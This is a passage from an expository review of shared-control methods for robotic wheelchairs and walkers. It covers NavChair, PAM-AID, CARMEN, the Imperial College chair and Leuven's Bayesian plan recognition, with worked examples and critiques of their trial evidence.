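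They also had to fill in the probability tables beforehand, based on the building and the tasks they expected the chair to perform. With ten locations and three modes, the tables needed 80 independent numbers: 30 for doors, 30 for walls and 20 for the modes. If the driver moved to another building or began doing different things in the same one, the tables needed new values, which the chair could not work out itself.

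In two experiments from Simpson's 1997 doctoral thesis, the combined method selected modes better than sonar evidence alone and compared favourably with a human expert. Simpson and colleagues give no figures for either comparison. The result supports adding a map to the sonar, at least in a building where somebody has prepared the tables. It is weaker evidence on whether automatic selection is better than manual selection for a driver with a disability, who would otherwise have to choose modes while steering.

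### Using the driver's reactions as evidence

The Michigan team had also tried to infer the right mode from the driver's behaviour. In what Levine and colleagues call stimulus response modelling, the software briefly shifted the joystick's zero point, which nudged the chair off course, and recorded how the driver corrected it. It continually refitted a mathematical model of these corrections. A change in the model's parameters indicated that the driver was steering differently, perhaps because of a new goal.

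In preliminary tests with two people, a single response was enough to tell driving in an open room from driving in a hallway with 80 to 94 percent accuracy, rising to nearly 100 percent as responses accumulated. These results are promising but fall short of what mode selection needs, because sensors can also distinguish a room from a hallway. The doorway problem requires telling apart two intentions in the same surroundings, and the reported accuracies do not cover that case.

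Stronger nudges make the model of the driver more accurate but can make the driving worse. The team later replaced deliberate nudges with the course changes the software already made to avoid obstacles, and measured how the driver reacted to each one. In tests with five people, these course changes provided enough information to model the driver.

### Manual and automatic selection on other chairs

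Other research groups divided the choice differently. Simpson's 2005 review includes these examples:

| Chair | Modes or behaviours | What selects them |
|---|---|---|
| VAHM, University of Metz | Autonomous navigation, wall following, obstacle avoidance | The driver |
| RobChair, University of Coimbra | Collision avoidance, wall following | The driver |
| Smart Alec, Stanford University | Collision avoidance, target tracking, wall following | The driver |
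| Wheelesley, MIT | Indoor and outdoor navigation | Software |
| Rolland, University of Bremen | Turning in place, wall following, replay of a taught route | Software, from landmarks and later from obstacle density |
| Osaka University's chair | Wall following, target tracking, obstacle avoidance | Software, from a map and later from sonar |

With manual selection, the driver, the only one who knows the goal, chooses the mode, so no change comes as a surprise. This suits VAHM, where the driver only occasionally chooses between driving and handing over the whole trip. Switching by hand at every doorway would be tiring. Automatic selection removes that work, but the driver may not notice a mode change, which is one source of mode confusion.

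The chairs whose software selects the operating mode also differ in how much they have to infer. Wheelesley had to tell indoors from outdoors, which depends on the place and hardly at all on what the driver wants. Rolland and the Osaka chair relied less on landmarks or a map and more on cues from their immediate surroundings. This reduces the preparation needed for a new building but gives up the knowledge of particular places that improved NavChair's choices.

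A project in Dublin included the user's input in the evidence. Lacey and MacNamara (2000), in *Context-Aware Shared Control of a Robot Mobility Aid for the Elderly Blind*, describe PAM-AID, a motorised walker, rather than a wheelchair, for frail people with impaired vision. An earlier version switched between automatic behaviours, such as wall following, and manual steering. Users found the automatic mode easy to use but had trouble understanding when to switch.

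In the later version, the user pressed a switch for forward, left or right. A Bayesian network estimated what the user wanted to do by combining the press with evidence about doors and the shape of the corridor, mostly from a laser scanner. The driver's input can change such an estimate considerably, even when the sonar readings stay the same. In the NavChair example, the probability of door passage was 0.63. Suppose a push towards the door has a likelihood of 0.9 if the driver wants to go through it and 0.3 otherwise. After such a push, the probability rises to 0.84. If the driver steers past the door instead, with likelihoods of 0.1 and 0.7, it falls from 0.63 to 0.20.

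Lacey and MacNamara also set fewer values by hand. Their software learned the tables for recognising corridors from 100 examples of each of six corridor types, although they adjusted some values afterwards and set the rest of the network by judgement. The walker needed no map. To keep its spoken announcements steady, it described a landmark only after the network had given it a probability of at least 70 percent for three sensor cycles in a row.

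The network also measured conflict between the user's input and the surroundings, such as a press of "left" in a straight corridor. Depending on its settings, the walker could ignore the conflict, act on its own estimate of the goal, or stop and explain. In one trial run, an 84-year-old woman with partial sight kept pressing "forward" as she reached a T-junction. The walker stopped and gave a spoken message, she pressed "right", and it made the turn, all in about seven seconds.

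Five residents of a nursing home, aged 67 to 95, tried the walker with and without this interpretation of their input. On average, they rated the detection of mistaken input 4 out of 5 for helpfulness and felt "quite a bit safer" with the network active. Those with poor vision valued it most at the ends of corridors, where it kept them from turning too far. Those who could see better complained that it stopped them from cutting wide corners, and several participants disliked giving up more control. The sample is tiny and the ratings are subjective. Lacey and MacNamara had deliberately made the walker intervene often, to bring out the contrast with manual control, and could have set it to intervene less for the people who wanted less help.

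## How CARMEN weighted driver and software by efficiency

NavChair gave the driver more authority in some modes than in others, so the balance could shift suddenly when the mode changed. Engineers in Málaga and Barcelona and clinicians at the Fondazione Santa Lucia, a rehabilitation hospital in Rome, developed CARMEN, a chair that shares control continuously instead. At every instant, it adds the driver's command to the software's, weighting each by its current efficiency.

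In *A new multi-criteria optimization strategy for shared control in wheelchair assisted navigation*, Urdiales, Peula and colleagues (2011) object to switching control between driver and software, partly because it makes the chair change direction sharply. They also worry that drivers who hand over all difficult manoeuvres never practise them and may lose the skills they still have.

CARMEN is a Meyra powered wheelchair with sensors that track its movement, a laser scanner at the front and an onboard computer. Its planner uses a potential field. In a corridor, the field's forces keep the chair parallel to the walls and midway between them. At a door, the planner steers according to the difference between the distances to the two doorposts. The driver's command acts as an extra force, which can keep the chair moving where the other forces cancel out.

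CARMEN's designers chose not to use a better planner, such as the dynamic window approach, because it would nearly always receive more weight than the driver. The wheelchair would then behave much like one that drives itself.

### Scoring a command

The software scores the driver's command and its own in the same way. Let θ be the direction of a command, measured from the chair's current heading, and let θ_target and θ_obstacle be the directions of the next target and the nearest obstacle. The three scores, as Urdiales, Peula and colleagues, in *An Adaptive Scheme for Wheelchair Navigation Collaborative Control*, define them, are then

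smoothness = exp(−C₁·|θ|)

directness = exp(−C₂·|θ_target − θ|)

safety = 1 − exp(−C₃·|θ_obstacle − θ|)

A command that keeps the current heading gets the full score of 1 for smoothness, and one that points at the target gets 1 for directness. A command that points straight at the nearest obstacle gets 0 for safety. The constants set how quickly each score changes with the angle. For example, a chair with a high centre of mass needs a large C₁ because sharp turns could make it unstable. A command's efficiency η is the average of its three scores.

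The target is normally a point where a planned route bends, so a driver who wants to go somewhere else gets a low score for directness. If there is no route, the software uses the chair's average recent heading as the target, so drivers score well by holding a steady course.

The motors receive

u = k·η_driver·u_driver + (1 − k)·η_software·u_software

The factor k lets carers raise or lower the driver's influence as a whole. It was 0.5 in most of the tests, which gives both sides the same constant, K1 = K2 = 0.5 in the team's early notation. In the terms of a linear blend, the software's share is

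α = (1 − k)·η_software / [k·η_driver + (1 − k)·η_software]

Smoothness and directness can be small but never zero, so neither efficiency can be zero. CARMEN therefore never gives full control to the driver or the software as long as k is between 0 and 1.

### One instant beside a wall

Suppose a driver has drifted to within 40 cm of the wall on the right and keeps pushing straight ahead at 0.6 m/s. The nearest point of the wall is 30 degrees to the right of the chair's heading, and the next target is 40 degrees to the left. The software proposes (0.5, 0.35), which counts here as a direction 35 degrees to the left. With all three constants set to 1 per radian, a value chosen for illustration, the scores are:

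| | Driver | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Directness | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Safety | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Efficiency η | 0.635 | 0.713 |

With k = 0.5, the weights are half of these efficiencies, 0.318 and 0.356, and the chair receives

v = 0.318 × 0.6 + 0.356 × 0.5 ≈ 0.37 m/s and ω = 0.356 × 0.35 ≈ 0.125 rad/s

The chair turns gently away from the wall. The software's share α is only 0.53, even though the driver is heading for the wall, because efficiency is an average and the driver's perfect smoothness makes up for much of the poor safety score. Even a command aimed straight at an obstacle can reach an efficiency of two thirds if it keeps the current heading and the target lies directly behind the obstacle. CARMEN therefore also needs a safeguard underneath the blend that stops the chair when something is closer than about 20 cm.

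The two weights in this example add up to 0.67 instead of 1. The chair follows the same curve as it would under an ordinary linear blend with α = 0.53, but at two thirds of the speed. A driver whose commands score badly therefore has less control and a slower chair. In later tests of a modified version, blindfolded volunteers said the joystick became harder to push when they steered the wrong way. It was an ordinary joystick, and they had noticed the chair slowing down.

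Another weakness of the safety score is that it depends on the direction of the wall but not its distance. The driver in the example would score 0.41 whether the wall was 40 cm or 2 m away. Fernández Carmona's doctoral thesis from Málaga, *AUTONOMIA ADAPTABLE POR PREDICCIÓN INDIVIDUALIZADA EN CARMEN* (2014), corrects this by adding the distance, as a fraction of the sensor's range, to the angle in the formula. With a range of 4 m, the same push scores 0.46 at 40 cm and 0.64 at 2 m.

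### The runs in Rome

The main trial took place in July 2007. Urdiales and colleagues report on 30 in-patients with a wide range of physical and cognitive disabilities, none of whom had driven a powered wheelchair before. Their average score on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point test of cognition, was 23.5, just below 24, the usual threshold for dementia. An earlier paper reports 36 in-patients but gives identical average disability scores, so the two papers almost certainly describe the same trial.

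Each person drove through a door about 90 cm wide between a room and a corridor, at least twice in each direction. All of them finished with CARMEN's help. Going into the room was harder because the driver had to decide when to start turning towards the door, and many stopped at that point to work out how to get in.

The doctors considered the door too risky for unassisted driving, so it is unknown how many in-patients would have finished that course without help. The in-patients drove unassisted only along the corridor, where all of them got to within a metre of the goal. Completing either course therefore does not show that the assistance helped.

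Urdiales and colleagues compared efficiency in the corridor. Unassisted drivers averaged 74 percent, the planner alone averaged 92 percent, and every driver scored higher with help than without. But the chair uses the same scores to set the weights, giving more influence to whichever command scores higher, so some rise in efficiency is built into the method. The number of collisions or the time taken would have been a more independent test.

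At the door, the planner's average efficiency fell to 59 percent because it swung from side to side between the posts. One woman steered through better, in an almost straight line, but had more trouble turning into the corridor afterwards. The combined command scored higher than either hers or the planner's. Continuous sharing can help in cases like this, where the driver and the software are each weak at a different part of the same manoeuvre.

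The team also measured how much of the time drivers were moving the joystick, as a sign that they were still using their skills. It first reported more than 90 percent in almost all cases, while the 2011 paper gives an average of 84 percent. However, apart from a little coasting, CARMEN moves only while the driver is using the joystick, so drivers had to keep pushing it to reach their destination. The figures therefore show that people took part, but not that their steering affected the route or that they kept their skills.

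### Two people who needed a smaller share

In a later test, 18 in-patients drove a route through Casa Agevole, a model flat at the hospital, that included a door, turns in both directions and narrow spaces. All 18 completed it with assistance. The team also found a statistically significant improvement in task performance (p = 0.016), which is more direct evidence for the assistance than the completion rate.

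Two in-patients who drove in the flat could not get through the main door with the standard setting of k = 0.5. They succeeded only after the researchers lowered k to 0.25 on medical advice (Fernández-Carmona, Fernández-Espejo and colleagues, *Efficiency based collaborative control modulated by biometrics for wheelchair assisted navigation*).

| | In-patient 17 | In-patient 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Age and cognitive score (out of 30) | 82, 3.1 | 84, 19.4 |
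| Unassisted | 0.51 m in 33 s, then stuck | 0.85 m in 64 s, then stuck |
| k = 0.5 | Stuck at the door | Stuck at the door |
| k = 0.25 | 5.91 m in 35 s | 6.06 m in 40 s |
| Efficiency of own commands, unassisted / k = 0.25 | 35% / 38% | 48% / 74% |

In-patient 17 had turned towards the door frame and kept pushing against it. With k = 0.5, her commands scored badly but still had enough weight to drive the chair into the frame again. In the worked example, lowering k from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the software's share from 0.53 to 0.77.

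These two cases are the clearest evidence that CARMEN's software could get people through a door when they could not manage it alone. The woman's own steering was hardly more efficient on the successful run, so practice probably doesn't explain her success. The man's steering improved a great deal. Fernández-Carmona and colleagues think stress had held him back, and that drivers began to agree with the chair once they saw it going the right way. He was also on his third attempt, so practice may have helped. For both drivers, efficiency weighting alone did not give enough help, and people had to change the setting.

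### Practice or assistance

In-patient 5 in the 2007 trial improved more than almost any figure for the whole group would suggest:

| Route | First time and distance | Later time and distance |
|---|---|---|
| Room to corridor | 110.56 s, 10.8 m | 56.01 s, 10.6 m |
| Corridor to room | 195.90 s, 24.66 m | 53.81 s, 11.01 m |

On the way out, the distance hardly changed, so the driver was moving faster or stopping less. On the way in, the first run covered more than twice the distance of the later one, which suggests a lot of wandering or manoeuvring. CARMEN assisted on all of these runs, so the change from first to last comes from practice, whether with the joystick, the route or the assistance itself. It can't show that a driver learns faster with assistance than without, which Urdiales and colleagues hope for when they suggest that shared control may help people learn to drive.

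The improvement was also much smaller for most people. After the first attempt, drivers took 6.9 s less on average, with a variation of 21.1 s. Since the variation is three times the average gain, a fair number of drivers probably did not get faster. Urdiales and colleagues call the average "not too meaningful" because it combines different routes.

To separate the effects of practice and assistance, the researchers would have needed some people to practise unassisted, or a random order of assisted and unassisted runs like the one in the first Rennes trial. Neither was possible for door crossing, the most important task, because unassisted crossing was banned.

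Fernández Carmona's thesis avoids this problem by using emulated drivers, computer models built from recordings of real in-patients, which do not improve between runs. On a route through the same flat, three of them took 108 to 147 s unassisted and 59 to 69 s with CARMEN's original weighting, over about the same distance. This is good evidence that the assistance itself can save time. However, the disagreement between driver and chair rose at least fivefold in each case, and an emulated driver does not respond, as a real one might, by getting annoyed and steering differently.

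### Drivers who fought the chair

The questionnaires from the 2007 trial were positive, although some people had noticed that the chair did not completely obey them. In later tests with 18 in-patients, drivers with better physical and cognitive abilities usually did worse than the rest. They realised that the chair was not doing exactly what they told it to and fought it. Some steered towards a wall to show that it was not obeying them. Their efficiency fell as the tests went on, and they often ended up complaining that the chair was faulty.

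The weighting makes this kind of conflict worse. If the driver in the worked example tests the chair by steering straight at the nearest point of the wall, the efficiency of the driver's command drops from 0.64 to 0.30. The software's share then rises from 0.53 to 0.71, and the chair slows down. The driver notices that the chair responds less to steering, which confirms the suspicion that something is wrong with it.

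To measure the conflict, the Málaga team introduced a metric called disagreement. In their papers on the 2007 trial, Urdiales and colleagues define it as the angle between the driver's command and the software's, but the team later used the angle between the driver's command and the one the chair executed. In the original example, the first definition gives 35 degrees and the second about 19. Some published figures are also angles while others are percentages, so they are best compared only within one paper.

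In the paper that proposed the adaptive scheme, Urdiales and colleagues found that people with lower cognitive ability agreed more with the chair. The 2011 paper qualifies this finding with a second measure, inconsistency, or how much a driver's commands vary in similar situations. Across all runs, disagreement averaged 25 and inconsistency 13. In-patients 4 and 5 had disagreements of 49 and 55 but inconsistencies of only about 4. Both had severe physical disabilities and cognitive scores close to 28. Urdiales and colleagues conclude that the two patients noticed the corrections and resisted them even though they needed help.

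In-patient 28 also disagreed with the chair, but probably for a different reason. His disagreement rose from 19 when leaving the room to 36 when entering it, and his inconsistency rose from 9 to 13. He seems not to have known how to make the turn, so the software was supplying a plan rather than overriding one. Disagreement alone would put him in the same group as the drivers who knew what they wanted. According to the thesis, disagreement is also a poor guide to cognition in people with marked physical disabilities, who may be unable to move the joystick as they intend.

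In-patient 5, whose times fell so much, had resisted the corrections, but this driver's disagreement decreased in the later runs. Part of the time saved may therefore have come from resisting the assistance less, in which case the assistance partly caused the slow first runs.

The team responded mainly by replacing the potential field with a planner that imitates the individual driver, so that people would notice the corrections less. Other versions adjusted k using the driver's pulse or a profile of driving skills. Raising k was a simpler option that was already available. Urdiales and colleagues mention 0.75 as a suitable setting for someone in good physical and cognitive condition, which would cut the software's share in the worked example from 0.53 to 0.27. Unless the paper on the 2007 trial says otherwise, k stayed at 0.5 in that trial, so the able drivers who objected to the corrections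 probably had the same setting as people who needed far more help.

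## How Imperial College's chair guessed the target

CARMEN's weights depend on how well the driver and the software are each steering at that moment. Tom Carlson and Yiannis Demiris, engineers at Imperial College London, built a chair whose weights depend on the driver's goal instead. The driver steers alone until the chair appears to be heading for a place on a list. The software's share of the steering then grows as the evidence for that destination gets stronger.

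*Collaborative Control for a Robotic Wheelchair* (Carlson and Demiris, 2012) describes the full system. The software had a map of the building the chair drove in. An upward-facing camera read paper markers on the ceiling, which gave the chair's position to within 5 cm and its heading to within 2 degrees. A laser scanner and sonar sensors detected obstacles.

Somebody also had to list the places where the driver might want to go, such as doorways and desks. In the main experiment, the list had three doorways. For everyday use, Carlson and Demiris suggest that the driver, a therapist or a relative could write the list. A driver going to a place that isn't on it gets help only with avoiding obstacles.

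### From position to confidence

The software calculates a confidence C for every target on the list:

C = exp(−d) · exp(−(2/π)·|θ − φ|)

Here d is the straight-line distance to the target in metres, θ is the chair's heading and φ is the direction of the target, both in radians. The constant 2 determines how much the angle matters, and Carlson and Demiris chose it by experiment.

For a chair one metre from a door and pointing 15 degrees (0.262 radians) to one side of it, the distance part is exp(−1) = 0.368 and the angle part is exp(−0.167) = 0.846, so C is about 0.31. With δ in degrees, the formula simplifies to C = exp[−(d + δ/90)], so pointing 90 degrees away from a door lowers C as much as being a metre further from it.

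The software helps only if C is above 0.2:

| Chair's position | C | Help towards the door |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m away, facing the door | 0.14 | None |
| 1.6 m away, facing the door | 0.20 | Just starting |
| 1 m away, 15° off | 0.31 | Yes |
| 1 m away, 60° off | 0.19 | None |
| 0.5 m away, facing the door | 0.61 | Yes |

Help also ends quickly once the chair passes the target point. The target is then directly behind it, and at an angle of 180 degrees, C stays below 0.14 at any distance.

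The formula has no term for the joystick. The driver's input changes C only by moving the chair, so the estimate always lags a little behind the driver's intention. C is also not a probability, so the values for different doors need not add up to 1. If several targets exceed the threshold, the software acts on the one with the highest C. For example, if one door is 15 degrees to the left and another 20 degrees to the right, both a metre away, they score 0.31 and 0.29, and the software starts guiding the chair to the left because of a five-degree difference. Argall's door detector, by contrast, waited until one door was clearly ahead of the next, and a Bayesian method like the one used in Leuven can continue to treat both doors as possible targets.

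### What the threshold does

A low threshold brings help early but also produces false detections, in which the software guides the chair towards a door the driver means to pass. A high threshold avoids these, but the software then misses some drivers who want to go through, or recognises their intention too late to line the chair up.

When a driver goes straight along a corridor past an open doorway whose target point is half a metre to the side of the chair's path, C peaks at 0.30 shortly before the chair draws level with that point. If the point is a metre to the side, C peaks at 0.16.

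| Threshold | Distance at which help starts, facing the door | Driver passing at 0.5 m | Driver passing at 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 m | False detection | False detection |
| 0.2 | 1.6 m | False detection | Left alone |
| 0.35 | 1.05 m | Left alone | Left alone |
| 0.5 | 0.7 m | Left alone | Left alone |

Raising the threshold to 0.35 would spare both passing drivers unwanted help, but it would also withhold help from the driver a metre away and 15 degrees off, who may need it most because the chair is not lined up with the opening. A threshold of 0 would always draw the chair towards some target, and a threshold of 1 would leave the driver in full control everywhere.

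Carlson and Demiris chose 0.2 because it gave the best balance between correct and false detections in an earlier experiment. *Human-Wheelchair Collaboration Through Prediction of Intention and Adaptive Assistance* (2008) describes the setting, an office with two narrow doors. The best value depends on how close people normally drive to doors they are not using, so a building with narrow corridors might need a higher one.

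### The safe path and the speed gain

Once the software has selected a target, it plans a short path there, which Carlson and Demiris call a safe mini-trajectory. It adds waypoints until a box drawn around the chair no longer touches anything on the map. The box is larger than the chair because drivers' arms and legs often stick out. The software also adds waypoints in front of the door so that the chair approaches it at a right angle, and joins all the waypoints with a smooth curve.

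The motors then receive

u = G · [(1 − C)·u_driver + C·u_software]

The part in brackets is a linear blend in which the software's share α equals C. The gain G is

G = (joystick push as a fraction of its full range) · cos(disagreement)

or zero if the cosine is negative. Disagreement here means the angle between the driver's command and the software's, measured as directions on the joystick.

In the example with C = 0.31, let the driver push the joystick fully forward, which asks for (1.0, 0). The software's command is (0.6, 0.31), a slower left turn that corresponds to a joystick direction 18 degrees to the left. G is then 0.95, and the chair receives

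v = 0.95 × (0.69 × 1.0 + 0.31 × 0.6) ≈ 0.83 m/s and ω = 0.95 × 0.31 × 0.31 ≈ 0.09 rad/s

The correction is gentle at this distance and gets stronger as C rises. If the driver's direction is 60 degrees off the path, G falls to 0.5, and at 90 degrees the chair stops. The slowing at Imperial was deliberate, to keep the driver in charge of the speed. CARMEN also slowed down when its driver steered badly, but that was a by-product of weights that did not add up to 1.

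The gain also prevents the chair from going faster than the driver asks and stops it when the driver releases the joystick, which a plain linear blend does not guarantee. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) also sets α according to confidence in the person's goal, but there the robot takes control when the person gives no input. That system caps α at 0.8 so that the person always has some influence. The Imperial formula has no such cap, and C approaches 1 as the chair reaches the target.

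The gain also has drawbacks. It applies in full as soon as C passes the threshold, even if the driver is steering perfectly. By the published formula, a driver pushing the joystick halfway in the direction of the path slows from 0.5 to 0.3 m/s at that point, even if the software commands full speed. Turning on the spot is also a problem when the path leads straight ahead, because a sideways push is at right angles to it and G is then zero. If the software chooses the wrong door, the driver has to steer out diagonally or reverse along the path until C drops below 0.2.

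### The search for a safe direction

The path planner works from the map, so a separate obstacle avoidance function deals with people, moved furniture and anything else the map leaves out. It predicts the area the chair will cover in the next tenth of a second, adds a margin that grows with speed, and compares this safety zone with the laser readings. If they overlap, it rotates the zone in small steps, up to 45 degrees to either side of the joystick direction, to find the nearest clear direction. If that direction differs a lot from the blended command, the chair turns towards it and slows down in proportion to the difference.

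Carlson and Demiris preferred this deflecting safeguard to NavChair's method because NavChair needed about 18 cm of spare width to get through a gap 70 percent of the time, and their narrowest door left only 10 cm. The speed-dependent margin has to provide most of the protection, because at its top speed of 1 m/s the chair travels only 10 cm in a tenth of a second but would need 53 cm to stop, given the reaction time and braking assumed earlier for safeguards.

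### First tests at a doorway

In 2008, Carlson and Demiris tested an earlier version with 17 people, who each drove through one door with and without help. This version gave drivers less control. Before the first waypoint, a driver could steer away with a large joystick movement, but after that the software set the direction and the driver controlled only the speed.

With help, 13 of the 17 people kept closer to the safe path, and six of them more than halved their deviation score. The other four did slightly better on their own. The improvement was statistically significant (p < 0.008), but the measure favoured the software, because the "safe path" was the line the software steered along. The chair also took about twice as long with help, partly because the designers had put accuracy before speed.

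Another 20 people drove through three doors. Their paths improved less clearly at the door with the straightest approach (p < 0.042) than at the other two (p < 0.011 and p < 0.009). This suggests that the help mattered less where drivers were already lined up with the opening and had little need of a planned path.

### Driving while distracted

The 2012 experiment counted collisions, a more independent measure than closeness to the software's own path. Carlson and Demiris recruited 21 able-bodied volunteers aged 17 to 47 to drive a circuit through cluttered offices, a corridor and three doorways. The volunteers drove with the right hand while playing a reaction game with the left, in which one quarter of a screen lit up at random and they had to press the matching button as quickly as possible. A head-mounted eye tracker recorded where they looked.

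The game simulated tasks people do while driving a wheelchair, such as looking for items on a shop's shelves. The researchers told everyone that safe driving was the priority. Each person practised before the recorded lap in each condition, and half started with help and half without, so practice is unlikely to explain the differences.

| Measure | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers who collided at least once | 76% (16 of 21) | One collision in all |
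| Mean time for the circuit | 32.6 s | 36.3 s |
| Mean reaction time at doorways | 706 ms | 521 ms |
| Mean reaction time elsewhere | 531 ms | 470 ms |
| Wrong buttons pressed | 9.2% | 6.6% |

The one collision with help happened because a bearing in a front castor had broken and the wheel could not steer. Help added 3.7 s, an 11 percent increase, which is much less than the slowdown in 2008. Three people were faster with help, because without it they had hit something head on and had to reverse.

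Joystick movements also became smoother. Their jerk, a measure of how abruptly they change, fell by 23 percent (p = 0.0015). Without help, many drivers had made rapid side-to-side corrections.

The collision result is by far the strongest. The drop in reaction time at doorways only just reached significance (p = 0.045), and the drop elsewhere did not (p = 0.136). Still, reactions at doorways were 175 ms slower than elsewhere when drivers had no help and only 51 ms slower when they had it, which fits the idea that help makes doorways easier. In the questionnaire, drivers agreed less strongly that they had to concentrate hard on driving when they had help, but their answers on whether the chair was easy to manoeuvre, natural to drive or predictable did not differ significantly.

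The 76 percent collision rate comes from able-bodied people playing a deliberately distracting game in a chair they had just learned to drive, so it is weak evidence of how often wheelchair users crash. The drivers had to go through all three doors on the list and never wanted to pass one of them by, so the experiment shows that the help works when the target is right but hardly tests the guessing. It also had no condition with obstacle avoidance alone, which might have prevented some or most of the collisions without any estimate of the goal.

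### Where the drivers looked

With assistance, the drivers' gaze spread 15.8 percent less horizontally and 18.0 percent less vertically (p = 0.001 for both), and most drivers spent more time looking at the game. In a pilot study, however, eye movements had increased and become more chaotic under assistance, as Carlson and Demiris reported in *Using Visual Attention to Evaluate Collaborative Control Architectures for Human Robot Interaction* (2009). They concluded that drivers needed help to form a correct idea of what the chair was doing.

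By 2012 Carlson and Demiris had added obstacle avoidance, and they think it made people more comfortable with the system. This is plausible, since drivers who trust a chair to avoid obstacles have less reason to watch for them. But a driver who looks around less may not notice an obstacle that the sensors miss.

### One wheelchair user

Carlson and Demiris repeated the experiment with a woman who has arthritis and complex regional pain syndrome. She normally uses a manual wheelchair but switches to a powered one for shopping or longer trips.

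Without the chair's help, she had two minor crashes. In one, she turned too early while leaving a doorway and caught a drive wheel on the frame. In the other, she came down the corridor fast, overshot the door and hit the frame with her footplate. She had no crashes with help, because the chair delayed turns until it was clear of the frame and slowed to line itself up with narrow gaps. She was also slightly faster with help, since she did not have to reverse after a crash.

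Her reaction time fell from 860 to 583 ms at doorways and from 1,032 to 541 ms elsewhere. Jerk fell by 34 percent. The spread of her gaze fell by 41.1 percent horizontally and 45.7 percent vertically, more than twice the average reduction among the able-bodied drivers. Carlson and Demiris suggest that an experienced wheelchair user normally watches for obstacles more closely, and so can cut back more.

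She had not expected the help to make manoeuvring easier, but found that it did. The chair also let her get close enough to a water cooler to fetch a drink, which a safeguard with wide margins might have prevented. But she felt that the chair sometimes overcompensated when it predicted a collision, and she noticed that it could not detect overhanging tabletops, which a driver looking elsewhere might well hit.

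Her results show that even a competent driver can benefit when distracted. They do not show what the chair would do for someone with tremor or poor control of the joystick, whose unsteady path would also give the software weaker evidence of the goal. The nearest thing to evidence on such drivers is a professional opinion. Carlson and Demiris, in *Robotic Wheelchairs* (2010), asked a research physiotherapist to assess the chair, and he thought it responded smoothly and could help some specific patients. One was a man with poor arm and hand control who had been refused a powered chair until someone modified the joystick and severely limited the chair's speed. The Imperial chair could instead have slowed down only where the surroundings required it. The physiotherapist's main objection was that the laser scanner got in the way of folding up the footplate, which many patients need to do to get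 into the chair.

### Help and the driver's skill

Like CARMEN's designers, the Imperial team considered how assistance might affect drivers' skills. *Increasing robotic wheelchair safety with collaborative control* (2010), an earlier report on the reaction-game experiments, gives the aim as helping people drive safely without "curtailing the natural development of their skills". In *Lifelong robot-assisted mobility* (2009), Demiris and Carlson warn that the long-term effects of the help are unclear. They do not want the chair to help constantly and unconditionally, because people who never get to overcome a challenge may lose morale and develop less. This is a concern rather than a finding, and the 2012 experiment could not test it, since each volunteer took only about 40 minutes, far too short a time to show any loss of skill.

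Demiris and Carlson's proposed solution borrows psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of the "zone of proximal development", the range of tasks a person can manage with help but not yet alone. The software would record how much help the driver needed with each part of a manoeuvre, then use those records to estimate the total help required for the next one. For parts that follow one another, the estimate could be the most help that any one of them had needed. If the estimate was below a limit set by the driver or a clinician, the task would count as a suitable challenge. They also suggest giving more help in public than in private, where a mistake is less embarrassing.

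They did not test this scheme on drivers. In *Online Modulation of the Level of Assistance in Shared Control Systems* (2012), Carlson, Leeb and colleagues later adjusted the amount of help according to the driver's measured performance, but they used a simulated robot.

*A robotic wheelchair trainer* describes a chair that also teaches children to steer, using haptic guidance (forces that physically guide their movements). In the team's earlier simulator experiments, this guidance helped less skilled people most. The Imperial chair corrects the command after it has left the joystick, so drivers feel no such guidance in their hands and may get through a door without learning how to steer through it unaided.

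## How Leuven's chairs weighed several possible plans

Engineers at KU Leuven in Belgium built software that, unlike the Imperial chair's, infers the driver's goal directly from current and earlier joystick signals. It assigns a probability to every plan the driver might have and updates all the probabilities with each new signal.

The work began as a criticism of chairs with hard-coded switching between operating modes. In *A model-based, probabilistic framework for plan recognition in shared wheelchair control* (2003), Demeester, Nuttin and colleagues also point out that many chairs' navigation software only approximates the limits on how a wheelchair can turn and accelerate, so the chair can fail at the manoeuvres its driver finds hard. Their software first estimates the driver's plan, then uses a motion planner that respects those limits to help.

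### Updating the belief

Demeester, Hüntemann and colleagues (2009), in *Augmenting information from Brain-Computer Interfaces through Bayesian plan recognition*, define a plan as a trajectory from the chair's present position and speed to a goal position and speed. Stopping at a desk and driving past it are therefore different plans. In a simplified form that looks back only one step, the probability b of plan i after joystick signal number k is

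b_k(i) = η · p_user(u_k | i) · Σ_j p_process(i | j) · b_{k−1}(j)

The sum on the right predicts what the driver wants now from what the driver probably wanted a moment ago. Its first factor, p_process(i | j), is the probability that a driver with plan j has switched to plan i. In the 2009 experiment, each goal kept its probability as the chair moved, which amounts to assuming that the driver never changes goal. The factor p_user is the driver model, the probability that this particular driver gives the signal u_k while following plan i. The constant η makes the probabilities add up to 1.

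Take a corridor with a door on the left. The driver wants either to go through the door or to carry on straight, and the interface has three signals. Here are invented driver models for two people, one of whom cannot steer left:

| Signal | Typical driver, left door | Typical driver, straight on | Cannot steer left, left door | Cannot steer left, straight on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
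| Forward | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Right | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

The second driver can face the door on the left only by turning right, most of the way round, so a push to the right is more likely when she wants that door.

Both plans start at 0.5. If the typical driver pushes left, the probability of the left door becomes 0.5 × 0.70 / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.875. The next two signals update it in the same way:

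| Driver and signals | Model in use | After signal 1 | After signal 2 | After signal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical: left, left, forward | Typical | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Cannot steer left: right, right, forward | Typical | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Cannot steer left: right, right, forward | Her own | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

If the model is wrong, the software assigns a higher probability to the wrong plan at every step. Waiting for more signals doesn't help, because the software interprets them with the same model.

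An accurate model can't supply information that the driver has no way to express. Suppose there is also a door on the right, and she pushes right with probability 0.8 and forward with probability 0.2 when she wants it. After the same three signals, the probabilities are 0.46 for the left door, 0.47 for the right door and 0.07 for straight on. She probably wants a door, but the software can't determine which one.

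### Three ways to act on the belief

*Learning Shared Control by Demonstration for Personalized Wheelchair Assistance* (Kucukyilmaz and Demiris, 2018) reports that the Leuven group compared three rules for deciding how to help the driver based on such a belief.

Maximum likelihood ignores the history and selects the plan that best explains the current signal. For the typical driver above, it selects the left door twice, and then a single forward push makes it switch to straight on. A driver with a tremor would make it switch constantly.

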